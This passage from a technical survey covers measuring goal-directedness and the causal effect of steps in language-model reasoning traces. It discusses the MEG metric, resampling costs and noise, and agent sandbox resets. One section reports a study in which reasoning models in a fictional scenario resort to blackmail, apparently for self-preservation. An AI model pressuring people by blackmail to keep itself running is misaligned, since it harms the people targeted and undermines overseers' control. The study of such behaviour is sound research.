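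The calculation needs a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a value. For every level of success an agent could have, it finds the most random policy that achieves that level. In a single decision, these policies choose each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta u}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility. The parameter $\beta$ is zero for random choice, grows with competence, and is negative for an agent that avoids the goal. MEG uses the $\beta$ that best predicts the agent's behaviour:

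$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_\beta\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(\ln\pi_\beta(a_t\mid s_t)+\ln n_t\big)\Big]$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_\beta$ is the model policy, and $n_t$ is the number of options at step $t$. Adding $\ln n_t$ subtracts what random guessing would achieve.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse, which moves towards it 80% of the time. The best model policy also does so 80% of the time and has an average log probability of −0.50 nats. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69 nats, and so does one that always moves away, because MEG measures only how consistently the mouse behaves with respect to the goal.

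This is the reverse of effective empowerment. Given where the cheese is, the 80% mouse has an effective empowerment of 0.72 bits and a MEG of 0.28 bits. The perfect mouse has an effective empowerment of 0 bits and a MEG of 1 bit. In this example the two measures always add up to 1 bit, so raising one lowers the other.

In a longer task, the value of an action depends on what the agent does later. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step, calculating the value of each action in each state. It then adjusts $\beta$ until the model policy has the same expected utility as the agent. When the goal is unknown, a neural network represents the utility function, and the algorithm adjusts the network as well. The algorithm may not find the best utility function, in which case the result is too low.

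The experiments used a 4 by 10 grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blew the agent towards it. MEG fell as the policy became more random. It also fell when MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal area, because reaching an easy goal is weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. When the algorithm could choose the utility function, MEG stayed high as the goal area grew. The agent always headed for the nearest part of the area, and a utility function with a narrower goal predicted this behaviour better.

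A language-model agent has far too many states for this backward calculation. MacDermott and colleagues say the method may be intractable in large problems, and it also requires running other policies in the agent's environment. Finite samples also bias the estimate, a problem they avoided in their tests by using known policies. If a mouse moves at random and an experimenter watches ten moves, fitting $\beta$ to them gives an average MEG of about 0.05 nats instead of zero. Fitting a whole neural network as well could make the bias much larger, so an experimenter should fit the model on some runs and score it on others.

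### Does the score depend on the observer?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such score can be objective, because it measures how well an observer's model fits a system rather than a property of the system itself. Their main argument is that behaviour does not determine how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and the same behaviour fits all three.

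They also describe cases in which random and optimal behaviour look the same, such as a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes. These cases pose little problem for MEG, because when every action has the same expected utility, the model policy is random for every $\beta$ and the score is correctly zero.

If there are two mice, each one's best move may depend on what it expects the other to do. The observer then has to model each mouse's beliefs about the other, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that real AI systems usually interact with people and other systems, so the single-agent case is unusual.

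Defenders of MEG can accept much of this. MacDermott and colleagues already say that the score depends on the chosen variables and describe it as the evidence those variables provide. For example, any deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would be uninformative. But once the variables, the possible utility functions and the environment are fixed, two observers should calculate the same score. A basin share similarly depends on the distribution of disturbances but is still a fact about the system.

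Experiments can also narrow down the description of the goal. The three explanations predict different behaviour if experimenters replace the cheese with a different piece or feed the mouse first. MacDermott and colleagues suggest using interventions like these to distinguish true goals from ones that happen to fit. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves are open to treating such measures as useful tools, provided that researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only in suitable settings.

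This reply seems adequate for comparing two agents in the same environment with the same variables. It is weaker for comparisons across environments, because the maximum score grows with the number of decisions and options. Dividing by the maximum doesn't solve the problem. Doing so gives 0.28 for the 80% mouse, but if the observer adds a third option, staying still, which the mouse never takes and which gets it no cheese, the result rises to 0.42 even though the mouse's behavior hasn't changed.

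## Counterfactual rollouts of language models: cost and noise

Telling apart two possible goals requires interventions, and the text a language model has written so far is the easiest part of its run to change. Many recent models write out long reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. An experimenter can cut the trace at a chosen point, let the model continue from there many times, and count the final answers. Cutting the trace just before a step and again just after it gives two distributions of answers, and the difference between them is the step's effect.

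For example, suppose 40 of 100 continuations from just before step 30 reach the right answer, and 70 of 100 from just after it do. Step 30 then appears to raise the success rate by 0.3. In the first set, the model writes its own replacement for step 30 each time, so 0.4 is in effect a basin share where $\mu$ is the model's own distribution of next steps. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) instead corrupts a step and regenerates everything after it, although only on ten questions. This uses a different $\mu$, so it may give a different share.

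### The bill and the noise

If a trace has 100 steps and 5,000 tokens, an average of 2,500 tokens remain after a cut. Running 100 continuations from every step therefore takes $100\times100\times2{,}500$, or 25 million tokens, which is 5,000 times the length of the trace. (The runs that start just after step 30 also start just before step 31, so each cut needs only one set.)

When success rates are near one half, the difference between the rates in two sets of 100 runs has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/100+0.25/100}$, or about 0.07. That is small compared with an effect of 0.3, but an experimenter who examines 100 steps will notice the largest difference. Even if no step had any effect, the largest apparent increase would be about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.18, and the largest apparent drop would probably be similar.

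| Runs per cut | Tokens for one trace | Standard error of a difference | Largest apparent increase among 100 steps with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 7.5 million | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 12.5 million | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 25 million | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 100 million | 0.035 | 0.09 |

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that a test of a single step with 50 runs on each side has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.28. Detecting an effect of 0.1 as reliably would take about 392 runs on each side, before any correction for testing many steps.

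### What counts as a step's importance

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B. They chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They ran 100 continuations from each sentence. The traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, so resampling an average trace this way would take about 30 million tokens.

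The model often replaces a sentence with another that means the same thing, and such a run reveals little about whether the sentence matters. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the runs in which the replacement $T_i$ differs in meaning from the original sentence $S_i$, judging by embeddings. They define counterfactual importance as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the distributions of final answers $A$ without and with the sentence:

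$$\text{importance}(S_i)=D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,p(A\mid T_i\not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A\mid S_i)\,\big]$$

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps scored higher than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. In one trace, the model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until the 13th sentence, where it began converting the number to decimal first. The rate of reaching the right answer, 19, then rose sharply. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern across sentence types.

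Noise raises this divergence, as it does estimates of mutual information. With two possible answers and 100 runs on each side, a sentence with no effect scores about 0.01 nats on average. If only ten runs have a different replacement, the average rises to about 0.06, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores based on fewer than ten are unreliable. The bias probably doesn't explain their main result, because resampled calculations tend to resemble the originals, which leaves fewer usable runs, so the bias should raise scores for calculations more than for plans.

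Du and colleagues instead measure a step's advantage, which is how much the step changes the probability that the run ends in the trace's own final answer. They don't filter the replacements, so a calculation that the model would always carry out has an advantage of zero, even if the answer depends on it. Counterfactual importance, by contrast, measures whether the outcome would change without the step.

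Removing a sentence once may not keep its content out of the trace, because the model can generate the same content later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) defines a sentence's resilience as the number of interventions needed before its content stays out. It then calculates the sentence's importance using only runs in which the content never returns. Resilience is close to the idea of an attractor, since it measures how persistently the model returns to the same content after a disturbance.

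One study tested four reasoning models in a fictional scenario where models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to preserve themselves. It used 20 traces per model that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. With a single edit, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. After runs in which the sentence's content returned were excluded, sentences that planned the blackmail were more important than the others, so the single edit had understated their importance. Statements about self-preservation disappeared after one to four interventions and had an importance of only 0.001 to 0.003 nats.

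The plans' importance may come partly from how importance is defined. For example, one plan sentence proposes an email threatening to expose a man's affair. If nothing similar ever appears in a run, blackmail is unlikely in that run, whatever the first edit did. The result for self-preservation is more secure because selecting such runs would tend to raise its importance too, yet its importance was still tiny.

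Macar and colleagues also compared two ways of inserting a new thought, such as a doubt about the plan. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the same meaning that the model itself had produced at that point changed it much more, and some eliminated blackmail. But both kinds changed the plan in the next few lines about equally often (65% and 67% of the time), so the difference may be in whether the change lasts. An experimenter who uses only handwritten sentences could therefore overestimate how robust a model is.

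### How much of the volatility is noise

A trace's success rate often jumps up and down from one step to the next. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) took such jumps as evidence of forking tokens, which are single tokens that send the text towards a different outcome. They tested GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. At each token of an answer, they tried every reasonably probable alternative and ran 30 continuations from each. In one trivia question, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, remained the most likely until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability moved to Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were only punctuation marks or spaces. Bigelow and colleagues concluded that the model's uncertainty was much more chaotic than its confident final answers suggested.

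Two years later, *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) found that most of the chaos was sampling noise. With more continuations, the curves became smooth except at a few sharp forks. The study ran 200 continuations per alternative on 100 multiple-choice questions, and up to 1,000 per alternative on two of them. It resampled Llama-3-8B-Instruct at every token and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size at every sentence. The dataset contains 1.77 billion tokens, or about 9 million per trace.

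The differences between repeated estimates shrank roughly as $1/\sqrt S$, where $S$ is the number of runs, as they must for independent runs. More importantly, little variation remained once the noise had shrunk. This corrects the earlier impression of chaos but does not contradict the claim that forks exist. The evidence comes from two small models answering multiple-choice questions. According to the paper, an AI agent carried out the research and drafted the text under human direction.

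Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by checking whether their results replicated. They ran 50 continuations at each step for several Qwen3 models on maths problems, then split the runs at random into two halves. When they tested each step separately, only 10% to 36% of the effects they found in one half also appeared in the other.

The paper's method assumes that the success rate stays level for a stretch of steps and then jumps. It pools all the runs in each stretch, so 25 steps with 50 runs each provide 1,250 runs, enough to detect a jump of 0.1. Between 97% and 99% of the jumps found this way replicated. By this method, only about 2% of the steps written by the smallest model, without its thinking mode, changed the success rate by more than 0.1.

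The method works less well when the success rate changes gradually. In simulations, it attributed a steady climb over five steps to a single step 81% of the time. Du and colleagues estimate that at most 13% of their traces contain such climbs, but gradual climbs may be more common in other settings. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, then copied longer and longer portions of the resulting reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The share of runs that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually, with no decisive sentence. In such cases, the influence comes from the trace as a whole, and looking for a single step that caused it would be misleading.

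### Comparing with a fresh start

A token limit on continuations can make the success rate rise even when the model hasn't made a breakthrough. Suppose a solution takes 3,000 tokens and the experimenter stops every continuation after 1,500. Only runs that start in the second half of the trace will have enough tokens to finish, so the success rate will jump near the middle.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compares continuations of a partial trace with fresh attempts that have the same total number of tokens. It tests two small models, Gemma-4 E4B and Ministral-3 3B, on 89 maths problems, giving 178 combinations of problem and model. To show value beyond a fresh start, continuations of a partial trace had to succeed at least 75% of the time and beat the matched fresh attempts by at least 50 percentage points. Fresh attempts with 4,096 tokens also had to succeed less than 75%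 of the time. Only one of the 178 combinations met these conditions.

However, most of the 178 combinations couldn't have met them. In 84, the success rate never reached 75% and stayed there, and in another 43 it had already done so within the first 16 tokens. That leaves at most 51 in which a valuable passage could have appeared later in the trace.

In all nine cases where Bulut could match the budgets exactly, continuing the trace had a higher success rate than starting again, by a median of 0.31. This comparison favours the traces, because Bulut had selected cases whose traces did well near the end. In most of these cases, a fresh start with enough tokens could also reach 75%. Bulut concludes that, within the budgets tested, long reasoning mainly reaches the same solutions with fewer tokens, rather than solutions that a fresh start could not reach.

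Each of these estimates began with four runs. If the true success rate is 50%, four runs produce at least three successes 31% of the time, so Bulut added four more runs in 148 ambiguous cases. Of these, 55 were still ambiguous after eight runs.

Du and colleagues found that success was likely at every step in 24% of Qwen3-1.7B's responses with thinking mode off and 61% with it on. They take this to mean that more problems are effectively solved before the response begins. But a run from the first step of a trace includes all the reasoning that follows, so a high success rate there could equally mean that the model reliably works out the answer by many different routes.

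### Cheaper substitutes

The rollout that uses the least compute makes the model give its final answer immediately after a given sentence, which takes a few tokens instead of thousands. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times at each sentence. Calculations looked most important by this measure, whereas plans and doubts had looked more important under full resampling. The forced answers also didn't reveal the importance of the 13th sentence in the binary-digits problem, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal, because that decision doesn't help if the model has to answer before doing the conversion.

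*Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) also uses forced answers. It slightly changes the numbers in a step and measures the effect on the model's immediate answer. This is a reasonable test of whether the answer relies on those numbers at that point, but the model cannot correct the error before answering.

Other substitutes use attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. Bogdan and colleagues identified parts of the model that concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences. The attention a sentence received from these parts had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences, as measured by resampling. The researchers also blocked all attention to a sentence and measured how the model's predictions for later sentences changed. These changes had a correlation of 0.20 with the effects measured by resampling, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five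 apart.

Noise in the resampled values lowers these correlations, but not enough to explain such weak agreement. If half the variance in those values were noise, removing it would raise a correlation of 0.22 to only about 0.31. The methods disagree partly because they measure different things. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses masking to identify which earlier parts of a trace an existing sentence depended on, which doesn't require new continuations. Leaving the rest of the trace in place can also hide a step's importance. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that models often recover the right answer after an intervention on one important step, because other steps contain the same information.

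Du and colleagues tested a method that needs no rollouts, in which another language model reads the trace and judges which steps changed the outcome. The best judge scored 0.065, on a scale where chance gives about 0.02 and a second set of rollouts gives about 0.6. The text of a step can be a poor guide to its effect. In one trace, the model wrote twice, in similar words, that it might have made an error. The probability of its final answer didn't change the first time, but it rose from 52% to 94% the second time.

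Models were also trained specifically to identify the steps that change a response's outcome. When the original response was wrong, 55% to 60% of the steps these models were most confident about had changed the outcome, about the same share as for steps identified by a second set of rollouts. When the response was right, the share was only 8% to 16%, compared with 72% for the rollouts. Mistakes seem easier to recognize than the steps that lead to a correct answer.

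Another way to avoid running a trace to its end is to predict its result from the model's early activations. Bulut found that such predictions may reflect only how hard the problem is. On public data, a reconstruction of a published method ranked a successful run above a failed one 85% of the time using the first four tokens. When both runs were attempts at the same problem, it did so 50% of the time, no better than chance.

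Smoothing reduces the number of rollouts needed. Bigelow and colleagues look for sudden changes in the answers, then average neighbouring positions between those changes. With 30 rollouts at every fourth token, this was as accurate overall as using 3.3 times as many rollouts without smoothing. With 100 rollouts, smoothing gave no gain. It performed worst at the largest forks, where it was slightly less accurate than the raw data.

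Testing fewer positions has a similar drawback. With 30 runs per position, testing every 16th token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error near forks, because the wider spacing effectively missed the forks. Both methods save the most computation in stretches where little changes.

An experimenter can also pool similar sentences from many traces. Macar and colleagues did this to study how Qwen3-8B decides whether to interview job candidates. They generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled each sentence only once, and sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning. The average effect of a group of 1,000 sentences has a standard error of at most about 0.02. Pooling shows how much a type of statement usually matters, but not whether a particular sentence was decisive in its own trace.

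Adaptive allocation starts with a few runs at every cut, then concentrates new runs on the steps with the largest apparent effects. In the 100-step trace, 20 runs per cut would take 5 million tokens. Making 400 new runs before and after each of the top five steps would take about 10 million more. The standard error for those five steps would be 0.035 instead of 0.07, and the total would be 60% of the original number of tokens. The first stage would usually detect an effect of 0.5 but miss one of 0.2. The final estimates must come only from the new runs, because choosing the largest apparent effects favors steps whose first-stage estimates were too high by chance.

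Bogdan and colleagues left out sentences after the point where more than 98% of runs gave the same answer. If an experimenter stopped resampling there, and that point came halfway through a trace, they would generate only a quarter fewer tokens, because runs that start in the second half are short.

Rollouts also take up much of the time needed to train reasoning models. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao et al., 2026) cites measurements in which they took from about 70% to more than 90% of the time for each training step. Better scheduling and faster text generation can speed up measurement too, as long as they don't change the model's probabilities. Training methods that cut off long runs or discard uninformative ones are riskier to use for measurement. Long runs may end differently from short ones, so leaving them out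 could bias the estimated distribution of outcomes.

### Resetting an agent's environment

To restart a tool-using agent from an earlier step, the experimenter must first restore its environment to its state at that step. If the agent deleted a file at step 40, for example, the experimenter must put the file back before restarting from step 30. Otherwise, the experimenter will be comparing different environments as well as different steps.

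*DeltaBox* (2026) divides the state of an agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where it works, into files and the memory of running programs. Some agent systems use Git to restore only the files, so they lose things like an open debugging session. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores deleted and modified files, but only those it tracks within the agent's working directory.

A new run must start with files and a conversation from the same moment. *SPROUT* (2026) saves the whole file system after a turn's tool calls have finished, and starts new runs only from points where it can also recover the conversation. Each run gets a fresh virtual machine, so parallel runs can't alter one another's files. SPROUT doesn't save the machine's memory, however, so a program still running when the files were saved would have to start again.

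Restoring a machine is often quick. *DeltaBox* lists 0.12 to 0.7 seconds for one common type of virtual-machine snapshot, so 10,000 restores would take at most about two hours. If a full session lasts ten minutes and runs restart halfway through on average, the 10,000 runs take about 35 days of agent time. Some tools are much slower to reopen, and *TimeTravelContainer* (2026) proposes copying the live session instead of relaunching the tool from saved files. If a chip-design program took five minutes to reload, relaunching it for every run would add another 35 days. Gholipour and colleagues note that agents also spend time waiting for tools and rereading a growing context.

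A sandbox can't undo what has happened outside it. When *Agent libOS* (2026) restores an earlier state, it keeps its record of external effects and doesn't restore outside services. If an agent sent an email at step 35, the recipient still has it when a new run restarts from step 30, and 100 such runs could send 100 copies. *Planarian* (2026) includes remote state in its snapshots, but this can only work for services that allow their state to be restored.

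An experimenter could instead record the outside world's responses and replay them. That works until the agent makes a request that isn't in the recording, which is most likely to happen when the changed step has had an effect. Simulating the responses avoids this gap, but the result then depends on how accurate the simulation is.

When the agent must use a live service that only provides information, such as a search engine, the experimenter can alternate disturbed and undisturbed runs from the same checkpoint. Changes in the service then affect both groups about equally. The undisturbed runs also give the stochastic floor, as they did for Kaplanski's loops. If this floor is higher for runs further apart in time, the environment has probably changed.
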